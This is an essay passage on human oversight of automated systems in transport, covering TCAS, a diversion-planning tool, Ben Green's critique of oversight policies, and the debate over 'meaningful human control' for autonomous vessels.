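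These findings give good reason to doubt that adding a person always helps, but they cannot settle how to staff a cockpit. Most of the experiments measured average performance, while an overseer in transport is often there to catch rare errors with severe consequences. A safety case needs to count both the errors a person catches and the ones they introduce, because a person who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if the errors they catch would have killed people and the ones they introduce cause delays of a few minutes.

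In the TCAS case, the argument against intervention is strong, as the Überlingen collision shows. In the diversion case, its strength depends on what the crew can add. They may be worse than the tool at calculating fuel but know that a passenger needs a particular hospital. Dividing the work accordingly is promising, since the 2026 analysis found better combined results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, however, because experiments with divided work may also differ in other ways.

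### Green's critique of oversight policies

Ben Green raises a different objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies require. Requiring oversight can then legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can point to the person overseeing the algorithm instead of fixing or abandoning it. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should be able to review that justification.

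*Humanwashing* (2026) describes a related problem in marketing, where companies and commentators use flattering labels for a system without disclosing its possible drawbacks. For example, a shuttle company might advertise "human supervision" without publishing the share of errors its supervisors catch.

Green wrote about government decisions, but the argument applies readily to transport. Requiring pilots to confirm each TCAS instruction would not make a wrong instruction safer and would delay the right ones. The manufacturer and the regulator have to show that the coordination works before the aircraft fly. An airline that cites its pilots as a safeguard for the diversion tool should have to show in simulator trials that crews reject unsuitable airports.

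The main weakness of relying on institutions is that they can also fail, as Boeing's testing of the 737 MAX showed. When they do, it still helps to have someone in the cockpit who can switch off a faulty function. Demanding proof can also delay a tool that does more good than harm despite its errors, as the aid in Skitka's first experiment arguably did. Green's argument therefore better supports testing the human role before relying on it than removing the person's controls.

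### Meaningful human control

Supporters of *meaningful human control* look for control in the whole system, including its design and regulation. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions, which Calvert and colleagues apply to transport:

- *Tracking*: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, such as the wish not to injure anyone.
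- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

By this account, a person can have meaningful control without operating the controls. If a car stops for a school bus because its designers prioritized children's safety, the car tracks a human reason, even if nobody is watching. If nobody in the company understands when the car might fail to stop, the tracing condition is not met.

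*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) distinguishes "proximal" control by people close to the operation, such as drivers, from "distal" control by designers, regulators and society. This distinction makes meaningful human control a useful idea even when outputs come too fast for an operator. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) adds that people can need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis, which means that much of the control has to come from earlier design work.

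The idea is harder to use as a test. Calvert acknowledges that it does not yet give engineers explicit enough guidance. A company could claim to meet the tracing condition by naming a senior engineer as the responsible person, so an assessor would need to examine what that engineer knows and can change.

Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, use a stricter version. It requires a person to be closely involved in the system's ethically important decisions and to have the expertise to evaluate them. Deciding only when and how to use the system is not enough. They compare a person who authorises outputs without being able to assess them to someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

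This kind of control is often impossible at sea. Radio generally does not work under water, cables limit a vehicle's range, and sound is slow. At about 1,500 metres per second, a sound signal takes four seconds to reach a vehicle three kilometres away and return, not counting the time a person needs to decide. Even on the surface, bandwidth is low, and a master ashore cannot feel an unusual vibration in the hull. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that requiring a person to approve a highly autonomous vessel's decisions either slows the vessel down or makes the approval a formality.

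They think such a vessel can still be acceptable. Other safeguards can replace direct control if its operator can clearly demonstrate sufficient safety and the task raises no special ethical concerns. They cite the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, which call for more testing and stricter governance where people can exercise less oversight. However, they would rule out full autonomy for weapons, where they consider a responsible person essential.

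On Calvert's broader view, TCAS can be under meaningful human control because engineers coordinate the manoeuvres, regulators decide that TCAS prevails and instructors train pilots to follow it. Under the stricter view, a pilot who must obey at once probably doesn't have meaningful control, so the case for TCAS has to rest on its demonstrated safety. In the diversion case, the crew have time to meet even the stricter standard, provided they can judge the suggested airports and tell the tool about the passenger who needs a hospital.
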